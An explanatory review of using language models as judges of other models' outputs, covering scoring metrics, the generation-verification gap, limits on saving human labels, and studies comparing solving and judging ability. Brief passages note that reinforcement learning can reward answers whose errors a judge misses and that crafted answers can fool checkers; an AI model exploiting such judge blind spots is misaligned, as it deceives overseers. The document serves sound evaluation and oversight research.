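# Which Capabilities Make a Language Model a Good Judge of Other Models' Outputs

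## What it means for a model to judge, and how judging is scored

Developers and researchers now routinely use language models to evaluate the outputs of other language models. A model used this way is called a judge. It receives a task and one or more outputs, and it returns a score, a ranking or a verdict such as "correct". A judge that only decides whether an answer is correct is called a verifier, and one that describes what is wrong with an output is called a critic.

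People often choose the model that does best on the tasks themselves as the judge. That makes sense if the ability to do a task (generation ability) is the same as the ability to assess an attempt at it (evaluation ability). Researchers have tested in several ways whether the two are the same and which other abilities matter, and the results depend a good deal on how they score the judge.

### Where judges work

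Many benchmarks need judges because open-ended work has no answer key that a program could check. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of judge models that compares submissions in pairs on GDPval-AA, a set of 220 knowledge-work tasks. The wins and losses determine Elo ratings, as in chess. For *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal practice, three legal experts graded responses to at least a tenth of the questions. Of three candidate models, the one whose scores tracked the experts' most closely became the judge.

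Judges also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A simple program can often check mathematics or code. For tasks without such a check, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a judge that scores by written criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an unusual setup in which the network being trained is also the judge, and training improves its answering and judging together.

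A judge can also pick the best of several attempts. Models often succeed at least once in many tries, so good selection can raise the success rate a lot. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, pooled the attempts on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark for AI agents, and calculated that perfect selection from that pool would give a 98.9% success rate. Their own system, which uses a model as the judge, reached 86.5%.

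### Kinds of judging

A judge can score a single output (pointwise judging) or pick the better of two (pairwise judging). *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds listwise judging, which compares three or more outputs at once. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, describes the trade-off between pointwise and pairwise judging. Pairwise judging can require many more judgments as models are added, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise judging requires fewer, but it can miss small differences between two good answers, and its scores are likely to shift more when the judge model changes.

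Pairwise judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, or the longer one. To cancel the effect of position, researchers usually run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. The score then depends on how they treat contradictory verdicts. Zheng and colleagues counted these as ties. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counts them as errors, so a judge that picks at random each time scores about 25% rather than 50%.

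Scores can be too coarse to separate two attempts. On Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues found that a standard judge gave two different attempts the same score 27% of the time. They replaced the judge's single most likely score with an average over all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, this change raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. The model stayed the same, so part of the evaluation ability a study reports comes from the method used to extract the verdict.

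How well a judge scores depends on the standard its verdicts are compared with. That standard may be correctness, such as whether code passes its tests, or preference, meaning which answer people liked better. Zheng and colleagues used preference and found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Tan and colleagues object that preference is unreliable on hard questions, where crowdworkers short of time may favour an answer because it seems plausible or is longer. A judge that matched those votes perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. Tan and colleagues say a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass.

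The choice of standard can change which judge looks good. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models of April 2026. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Its fifth place should not count for much, because the MT-Bench scores were so close that tiny differences moved a model several ranks.

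However, preference and correctness sometimes match. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings of models from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy. But rankings average over many verdicts, so a ranking can be right even when a fair number of the individual verdicts are wrong.

Judges also differ in whether they see a reference answer, a known or supposed correct answer for comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends providing one for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge. With a reference, judging a maths answer can come close to checking whether two numbers match. Without one, the judge has to work out for itself whether the answer is correct, so this is the relevant setting for asking whether a judge must be able to solve the problem. Judges also normally work without a reference when they select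 among answers to new questions, since anyone who had the reference would not need to select.

Written criteria, or rubrics, can also help a judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic judging, which gives one overall verdict, from analytic rubrics, which score several qualities separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce quality to yes-or-no items. Checking whether a letter states the filing deadline takes much less skill than rating the letter from 1 to 10. Whoever writes an atomic rubric does a good part of the judging before the judge starts.

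### The measures, on one example

Suppose a model produces 100 answers and 70 are correct. A lenient judge accepts all 100. A selective judge accepts 56 of the 70 correct answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones.

| Measure | Definition | Lenient judge | Selective judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 70% | 80% |
| True positive rate | Share of correct answers that the judge accepts | 100% | 80% |
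| True negative rate | Share of wrong answers that the judge rejects | 0% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the true positive and true negative rates | 50% | 80% |
| Precision | Share of accepted answers that are correct | 70% | about 90% (56 of 62) |
| Verifier gain | Precision minus the accuracy of all the answers | 0 points | about 20 points |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | 0 | about 0.56 |

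The lenient judge is still 70% accurate without evaluating anything, because accuracy depends on the mix of answers as well as on the judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case, using a set of responses of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. One judge had 90% accuracy but caught only 57% of the violations, while another had 85% accuracy and caught 76%. Balanced accuracy ranks the second judge higher, at 81% against 75%. Pairwise tests mostly avoid this problem because each pair has one better answer, which keeps the labels balanced.

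Collot and colleagues also argue for balanced accuracy on theoretical grounds. Let x be the true share of a model's answers that are correct. A judge accepts a share equal to TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x), where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The difference the judge finds between two models is therefore their true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. This multiplier is known as Youden's J and equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For the selective judge, J is 0.6, so two models with 70% and 80% correct answers would appear to have 62% and 68%. Their ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from ten points to six.

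The argument assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every model's answers. Some judges may favour their own outputs or those of closely related models, which is called self-preference. This would violate the assumption, and a judge with high balanced accuracy could then still rank two models in the wrong order.

### Verifier gain

Balanced accuracy describes the judge, but someone who uses a judge to filter answers also needs to know how much better the accepted answers are. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced verifier gain to predict this improvement under rejection sampling, in which a model keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. Across 144 pairings of solver and verifier, the predicted gain tracked the real improvement, more closely with ten attempts per problem than with three. Verifier accuracy alone did not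 reliably predict the improvement.

Gain depends heavily on who wrote the answers. For a question that a model gets right with probability p, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the quantities from which precision follows:

precision = TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p))

With the selective judge's rates of 80% and 20%, and p at 0.7, this gives the 90% in the table. At p = 0.3, precision is 63%, a gain of 33 points. At p = 0.95, it is nearly 99%, but the gain is under 4 points because few answers were wrong to begin with. A judge with the same error rates on both can therefore show a much smaller gain on a strong model's answers than on a weak one's.

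Averaging over questions can also overstate what resampling would gain. The selective judge's 20-point gain applies only to the 62 answers it accepts. To raise accuracy on all 100 questions, the model has to retry the questions where the judge rejected its answer, and sometimes succeed. If the model always solves 70 of the questions and never solves the other 30, resampling on those 30 continues until the judge accepts a wrong answer, and overall accuracy stays at 70%. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by drawing 64 answers to each problem, computing the share correct among the accepted answers for each problem, and then averaging those shares. In this example, the gain measured that way would be zero, which is the right figure for anyone planning to resample.

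### Kappa and correlation

When the standard is human opinion, many studies report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The selective judge accepts 62% of the answers, and 70% of all the answers are correct, so the judge would agree with the correct labels by chance on 0.62 × 0.70 + 0.38 × 0.30, or 54.8%, of the answers. Observed agreement is 80%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of (0.80 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548), or about 0.56.

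The discount can be large. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of this drop, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The raw figure excludes comparisons that the human raters called a tie, and those ties likely account for much of the rest.

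Collot and colleagues argue against using kappa when the truth is known, because correcting for chance is then unnecessary and kappa changes with the share of answers that are correct. If 95 of the 100 answers were correct, kappa for a judge with the same 80% rates would fall from 0.56 to 0.22. Their argument seems right for verifiers, but kappa remains useful for matters of taste, where the only standard is other people's labels.

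When a judge and humans both give grades, studies usually report correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of values rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how near the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's compares only the rank order. A judge can correlate perfectly with humans on either measure without ever agreeing with them, for example by marking every essay two points below the human grade. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses correlation only as a first screen, then compares the judge's average kappa with three human annotators against a human-to-human baseline of 0.801.

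Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that these measures have no threshold for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. Their test estimates how often the model's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen annotator's, for instance by being closer to the majority. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples.

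### Three meanings of "separate"

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. Subtracting raw scores is a poor way to measure it, because random guessing earns 50% balanced accuracy at judging but close to nothing on maths problems with open answers. A model that scores 55% at judging and 30% at solving therefore barely beats guessing as a judge, even though its judging score is higher.

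The claim that evaluation separates from generation can also mean different things. One meaning is that models rank differently on the two abilities, so that the best solver is not the best judge. Researchers test this by measuring both abilities in many models and correlating the scores. A low correlation would suggest that benchmark scores are a poor guide to choosing judges, unless it results from noisy measurements. A high correlation would support choosing judges by benchmark scores, but it would not show that solving skill produces judging skill, since larger and better-trained models tend to improve at most things together. The result also depends on the range of models tested, since a correlation that is strong from the smallest models to the largest may vanish among the top five.

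Another meaning is that a single model can correctly judge answers to questions it cannot answer itself. Researchers have to test this question by question, by having the model answer each one and comparing its verdicts on the questions it got right with its verdicts on those it got wrong. Ranking models on both abilities is not enough, because the two rankings could be identical even if every model correctly judged some answers to questions it failed. The reverse also counts, when a model misjudges answers to a question it can solve. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 doing this with an elementary maths problem that it solved when asked separately.

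The weakness of this design is that the questions a model fails are also harder in general, and other models' wrong answers to them may be more convincing. Controlled experiments address this by varying the difficulty, the author of the answers, or the judge while holding the rest fixed. They can also give the judge a reference answer to test whether its errors came from missing knowledge. Weak-to-strong supervision, in which a less capable model judges or trains a more capable one, tests the same claim in practice.

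The remaining meaning is that training one ability leaves the other unchanged. Showing this requires an experiment in which researchers train a model on judging alone, or on solving alone, and measure both abilities before and after. Joint training of the kind in *DeepSeek-V4* cannot show it, because the model practices both abilities at once. Training experiments come closest to showing cause, but a failure to transfer is hard to interpret. The abilities may be distinct, or the training may have been too short or too narrow for the benefit to spread.

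## Theory: when checking an answer is easier than producing one

A judge can reliably assess answers it could not have produced only if checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one. Whether checking is easier depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) divides this generation-verification gap into computational, factual and aesthetic gaps, which have different causes.

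### Computational, factual and aesthetic gaps

The gap between producing and checking an answer is clearest when it is computational. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second because it only requires multiplying them. Finding the pair is practically impossible on an ordinary computer with any published method, and internet security depends on that difficulty. Sudoku is a milder case, since the solver may have to try many combinations while the checker only looks for repeated digits.

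NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. Whether the two classes are the same is still a major open question (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, 2026). Most experts believe they differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) reports talk of unpublished AI results, but nobody has published a proof either way. Davidson and colleagues therefore slightly overstate what is known when they write that solving is "provably harder" than checking for many problems.

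These problems are easy to check because each solution has a short certificate, information that lets a checker confirm the solution without repeating the search. The two prime factors are their own certificate, but in other cases the solver has to supply one. Zhou and colleagues mention dual certificates in convex optimisation, a branch of mathematics that includes finding the cheapest way to do something. Someone who proposes a plan costing $100 can attach a proof that no plan costs less, so the checker needn't look for a cheaper one. Language models often give answers without a certificate. If a model answers a competition maths problem with just "204", the judge may have no way to check it except to solve the problem.

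Checking a fact can be easier than producing it because recognition is often easier than recall. People often recognise a name that they could not have remembered unaided, and some psychologists think the two abilities rely on partly different mechanisms. Davidson and colleagues suggest a further reason why recognition is easier for language models. A model can answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" by choosing between yes and no, but to answer "What is the capital of France?" it has to produce the name from its whole vocabulary, and a longer answer gives it more chances to go wrong. In their training experiments, models learned to verify invented facts before they could state them, which fits this account.

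The size of a factual gap depends on how plausible the wrong answers are and how many of the proposed answers are wrong. A model can reject "The capital of France is Banana" more easily than "The capital of France is London". Davidson and colleagues subtract the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict, so if 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, a judge must exceed 90% accuracy to score above zero.

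A gap between judging and producing is harder to establish for aesthetic quality. Readers can recognise great prose without being able to write it, and Davidson and colleagues note that language models sometimes prefer a stronger model's output to their own. But aesthetic quality has no objective measure, so it is hard to tell whether a judge that prefers the stronger model's essay is recognising better writing or just favouring longer essays.

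Much professional work involves all of these gaps between checking and producing. A legal memo might cite a case, calculate a deadline and try to persuade a reader. A judge model could be much better at checking the citation than at recalling it, but no better at checking the calculation than at doing it.

### Wei's verifier's law

Jason Wei popularised the idea that many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei (2025) gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. Another example is BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that can require browsing hundreds of websites to answer. Once an answer is proposed, a checker can search directly for evidence that it meets the question's conditions.

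Wei does not think checking an answer is easier than producing one for every task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A new diet can be proposed in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition maths problem, and good tests can replace a tedious reading of someone's code. Preparation helps less when there are many correct answers. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would confirm some answers, but an answer missing from the list could still be correct.

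Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do that task. Tasks are best for training when everyone agrees on how good a solution is, and when the check takes seconds, handles many solutions at once, tracks quality closely and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps improving the ones that score well. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size.

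Many of the easiest checks in the essay use an answer key or a program. Developers mostly use language-model judges when they have neither, so the tasks judges face are probably less favourable than Wei's examples suggest. BrowseComp is more relevant, because a judge with a search engine could do the checking Wei describes.

### The case against a general rule

The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. He argues that people base this intuition on problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check. The evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that checking is easier than producing for problems whose solutions are easy to check.

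Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, that is, eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it halts. A more concrete example is producing a number that is the product of two large primes. Anyone with a computer can do this, but checking whether someone else's 2,000-digit number is such a product can be practically impossible, because the obvious way to check is to factor it.

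One reply is that a checker does not have to handle every possible submission. Someone who wants a program that halts can reject anything convoluted and ask for a simpler program, or for a proof that it halts. Whoever multiplied the two primes can supply them, so the checker doesn't have to factor the product. A judge can likewise require a model to show its work and reject any answer whose reasoning the judge cannot follow. This lowers the true positive rate, since the judge will reject some correct answers.

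This policy is less reliable when someone is trying to get a bad answer accepted. A program can look certain to halt but contain a trick that keeps it running. Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem without anyone intending it, because the judge also rewards answers whose errors it misses.

Another reply is that the judge can have help. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike discusses a model that writes a whole code base. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs in it, but if a second model points out a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier. This seems right for individual bugs, but confirming some bugs doesn't show that there are no others, and a judge has to rule those out before calling the code secure.

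Wentworth later took up the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post about differences with fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than saying it is easier than producing. If checking were easy, people could safely delegate most kinds of work. A defender of the weaker claim can answer that delegation only requires noticing a flaw to be easier than making a better product. For someone choosing a judge, though, it matters more whether checking is easy in absolute terms, because a judge may check much better than it solves and still be wrong too often to be useful.

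If a question has only one correct answer, checking can be only slightly harder than solving, because anyone who can solve the question can compare a proposed answer with their own. Checking can be much harder than solving in the halting example because there are infinitely many correct answers, and knowing how to write one halting program is little help in checking another.

### A judge that solves the question and compares

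A judge that can check answers only by solving the question itself and comparing results also gives a useful baseline. It solves a share p of the questions, and we assume for now that p is the same whether or not the candidate answer is correct. When the judge and the candidate are both wrong, their answers match with probability c.

If the candidate answer is correct, the judge accepts it exactly when its own answer is correct, so the true positive rate is p. If the candidate answer is wrong, the judge accepts it only by making the same mistake, which happens with probability (1 − p)c. This gives:

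true negative rate = 1 − (1 − p)c

balanced accuracy = [p + 1 − (1 − p)c] / 2

For a judge that solves 60% of the questions, the results are:

| Chance of repeating the wrong answer (c) | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 96% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so c is always 1 and balanced accuracy equals p. When many wrong answers are possible, c can be much lower, though models with similar training may tend to make the same mistakes.

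In this model, a judge can also show a generation-verification gap without any separate ability to check answers. With p at 0.3 and c at 0.1, its balanced accuracy is about 62%, more than twice the share of questions it solves. It rejects most wrong answers because two wrong answers rarely match. Better evidence of a separate ability would be a judge that beats this baseline, for example by accepting many correct answers to questions it gets wrong.

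The independence assumption is unrealistic, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that both the judge and the candidate solve 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The judge still solves 60% overall, but correct candidate answers come mostly from easy questions, which raises the true positive rate to 75%. Wrong answers come mostly from hard questions, where the judge is often wrong too. Balanced accuracy rises from 78% to 84% when c is 0.1, but falls from 60% to 56% when c is 1.

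The model leaves out much of what a good judge might do. A judge can check the steps of a solution, substitute the answer back into an equation, or notice that the answer contradicts the question, such as a negative length. It can also recognise a good argument that it would not have found. These abilities could put a judge above the baseline, but a judge could also fall below it if persuasive wrong answers mislead it on questions it would have solved alone. Real judges do seem to rely partly on solving. When Zhou and colleagues examined cases where judges had rejected correct answers, they found solving mistakes in the judges' reasoning.

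### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge that is a worse solver than the models it evaluates can reverse their ranking on a benchmark. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Two models both get the same 84 right, but the first also gets 6 more right and the second 11 more. The judge marks every extra correct answer as a mistake, so the first model scores 94 and the second scores 89, although their true scores are 90 and 95.

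Even a judge that agrees with the truth on 90% of a model's answers can overestimate or underestimate the model's score by up to 10 points. If it agrees at that rate for two models, it is guaranteed to rank them correctly only when their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

Researchers can correct such errors by adding some human labels, assuming the labels are right. One method is prediction-powered inference, which in its basic form computes:

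estimated score = average verdict on the unlabelled answers + average of (true label − verdict) on the labelled answers

Here a correct answer or an acceptance counts as 1, and a wrong answer or a rejection as 0. Suppose a judge accepts 75% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. Experts label another 200 answers and find that 70% are correct, while the judge accepts 78% of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is 8 points too high on the labelled answers, so we subtract 8 points from 75% and estimate that 67% of the unlabelled answers are correct.

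Dorner and colleagues show that the number of human labels this method saves, compared with using the labels alone, depends on ρ, the Pearson correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can make each human label equivalent to at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone, so it can save at most a share ρ² of the labels. They prove that no other unbiased method does better under the same conditions.

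Their main theorem applies when the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half the expert labels, however many verdicts it gives. A benchmark that needed 1,000 labels without a judge would still need at least 500.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. A judge with 90% agreement might reject 50 of the wrong answers and 50 of the correct ones. It then makes as many mistakes as the model does, half of its rejections are false alarms, and ρ² is only about 0.20. Even a judge that rejected all 100 wrong answers would, at 90% agreement, also reject 100 correct ones, and it could save 44% of the labels.

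The condition concerns how often the judge's verdicts match the truth, which can differ from how often it solves the questions itself. On yes-or-no questions, the two rates are equal for a judge that solves each question and compares answers, so the theorem applies whenever the judge is better than chance but no better a solver than the model. On questions with many possible answers, the judge's verdicts can be right more often than its own solutions. Under the independence assumption, a judge that solves 60% of the questions and has c at 0.1 would correctly grade 70.8% of the answers from a model with 70% accuracy. This is just outside the theorem's condition, but the judge could still save only about 27% of the labels.

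Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. In nearly every case, adding the judge's accept-or-reject verdicts made each human label worth less than two labels used alone, even for some judges stronger than the model they evaluated. The exception was leading 2024 models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat. The MMLU judges answered the questions themselves and compared their answers with the model's, so we can learn little from the MMLU results about judges that can check a model's reasoning.

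The limit is higher for a better judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, each label can be worth up to four labels instead of two. A judge could therefore save many more labels on tasks where checking is much easier than solving, or where developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge. In a later revision, Dorner and colleagues specify that their optimality proof assumes labels are drawn at random. A better way of choosing which answers to label might help, but in their tests, the gain from dividing the questions into groups rarely exceeded a factor of two.

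The theorem applies only to estimating a model's average score, so a judge that saves few labels can still be an excellent filter. The judge that rejected all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones could save at most 44% of the labels, but all 800 answers it accepted were correct, which is a verifier gain of 10 points.

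## Comparisons across models: do better solvers judge better?

In studies that test many models on both solving and judging, better solvers are usually better judges when the judge has to pick the correct answer. The correlation is less consistent when the judge has to apply a safety policy or match human grades.

### Picking the correct answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from MATH500 (maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks), then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, one at a time. The judging score counted only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Across the 11 models, the Pearson correlation between solving and judging was 0.795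 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+.

The design partly ties the two scores together, because one of the two answers always came from the judge. A judge that always prefers its own answer is right whenever it solved the question and the other model did not, which happens more often for a better solver. If the other model solves half the questions and the two models' errors are independent, the judge's judging accuracy equals its solving accuracy. Across a group of such judges, the two scores would correlate perfectly even though no judge had evaluated any answers.

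Some of the real judges came close to this. When Qwen2.5 72B had the wrong answer and the other model had the right one, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. Its judging score therefore came mostly from questions it had solved, so the correlations probably overstate how well solving ability predicts the judging of other models' answers. Lu et al. and Zhou et al. largely avoid this problem by pairing each judge with many different solvers.

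JudgeBench avoids it too, except when the judge is GPT-4o, which wrote all the answers. Tan and colleagues started with difficult questions that had known answers, taken from college-level exams, reasoning puzzles, competition maths and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and they kept those with at least one correct and one wrong answer. They also removed answers that the automatic checker had rejected only because of formatting. This left 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

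Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they have a similar style and a judge can't easily find the correct one by recognising the better writer. However, the benchmark may be unusually hard for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to every question in it. To check this, Tan and colleagues built 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's judging accuracy fell from 64% on GPT-4o's pairs to 45% on its own. But GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, so Claude's pairs were probably harder in general, and authorship explains only part of the fall.

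Tan and colleagues also asked four models to solve the JudgeBench questions directly. The table gives their accuracy in percent but omits the separate results for knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Maths, solving | Maths, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging | All questions, solving | All questions, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
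| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

Across all questions, the models rank in the same order at solving and judging, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. Four models are very few for that conclusion. The judging prompt also told each model to write its own answer before comparing the two responses, which encourages it to judge by solving. The correlation might have been weaker if the prompt had asked only for a verdict.

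All four models were better at judging answers to maths problems than at solving the problems themselves, but the reverse was true for coding. Gemini solved 64% of the coding problems but scored only 26% when judging answers to them, which is about what random picking would earn under JudgeBench's scoring. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors are easier to identify in maths than in code. Another likely reason is that a maths problem usually has one correct answer, so the judge can check a response against its own answer, while many different programs can correctly solve a coding problem.

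In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o was only slightly better than chance on JudgeBench. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues measured about 96% agreement with the correct labels for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. JudgeBench therefore no longer separates the best judges well, although it still separates strong judges from weak ones. Across the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Cohen's kappa ranged over 60 points on JudgeBench, against 13.5 points on MT-Bench. A study that measures judging with MT-Bench therefore has much less variation in judge scores for solving ability to explain.

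### Matching preferences

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models as writers and as judges of open-ended responses, using GPT-4o as the standard for both. A model's score as a writer was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred its response to one from an older GPT-4 model. Its score as a judge was how well its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's on the same kind of comparison, measured by Cohen's kappa.

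They call the correlation between the two rankings generation-evaluation consistency. Measured as a Spearman correlation, it was 0.839 on AlpacaEval, which has many open-ended requests; 0.971 on Arena-Hard, whose requests are harder and more technical; and 0.938 on WildBench, which has a broader mix.

These figures exclude AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard comparisons in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when Liu and colleagues swapped the order of the responses. This filter removed 58.3% of the items on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard. Without it, the correlations fall to 0.743 and 0.793. Filtering is reasonable because a verdict that depends on the order is a poor answer key, but it also removes the closest comparisons, where a judge most needs skill. The 0.971 correlation therefore applies to pairs in which GPT-4o found a fairly clear winner.

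A bigger problem is that GPT-4o set the standard for both writing and judging. Suppose GPT-4o favours long, carefully formatted responses. A model with the same preference will write such responses and also choose them as a judge, so it will score well in both roles whether or not the responses are better. Liu and colleagues' own results suggest that shared preferences affect scores. Their AlignEval benchmark, which scores models only as judges, was labelled once with GPT-4o and once with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of 23 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came tenth with GPT-4o's labels and first with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

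Shared taste is probably not the whole explanation. AlignEval, which ranks models by how well their verdicts agree with a strong model's, also correlated with Chatbot Arena, which ranks them by people's votes on their responses. The correlation was 0.856 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.885 with Claude's. So models that agree with a strong model's verdicts also tend to write responses that people like.

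However, AlignEval's high correlation with Chatbot Arena is weak evidence of a particular connection between writing and judging, because a test that involves no judging had a higher correlation in the same comparison. IFEval uses a program to check whether a model follows precise instructions, for example about formatting. Its scores correlated with Chatbot Arena at 0.919, higher than either version of AlignEval.

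### Where the link is weak

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether any benchmark predicts how well a model judges safety. The judges decided whether user requests or model responses were unsafe, and their decisions were scored against human labels. The researchers compared the judging scores of ten general-purpose models with the same models' scores on MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, IFEval, and two tests of how safely the models themselves behave. No benchmark consistently predicted judging scores across the three datasets.

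Knowledge came closest, with average correlations of 0.62 on a multilingual dataset and 0.68 on an English dataset about recent slang and events. These are not far below the 0.708 that Chen and colleagues found on MMLU. With ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a real link of moderate strength, and the results don't show that knowledge is irrelevant to judging safety.

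These comparisons show that benchmark scores are a risky way to choose a safety judge. Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, had the best score on the Korean version of MMLU but was the worst judge of Korean requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst judges on the multilingual dataset and the best on recent slang and events. Instruction-following did not correlate significantly with judging in any of the tests. A model that behaves safely can also judge safety badly, as GPT-oss-20b did on the English dataset.

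Judging scores on the three datasets also did not correlate significantly with one another. If a model's skill at judging safety varies this much across datasets, no single benchmark could predict all three scores well. Judges may also disagree with some human labels because they apply a different standard of safety. Alloula and colleagues found that judges often keep to their own standard when the instructions give another.

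Studies that compare models by size generally find that larger models judge better, but with large exceptions. In *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had ten models grade responses from 1 to 5 in seven languages and correlated the grades with human judgments. Within a family, the larger model was better. In English, the correlation rose from 0.627 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.757 for the 72B version, and from 0.503 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.713 for the 70B version.

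Across model families, size and general quality were poor guides to how well a model graded. On this dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, graded better than Llama 3.1 70B in all seven languages, even though people liked GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses much less. In the Chatbot Arena ranking that Liu and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 70B was 56th and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 100th.

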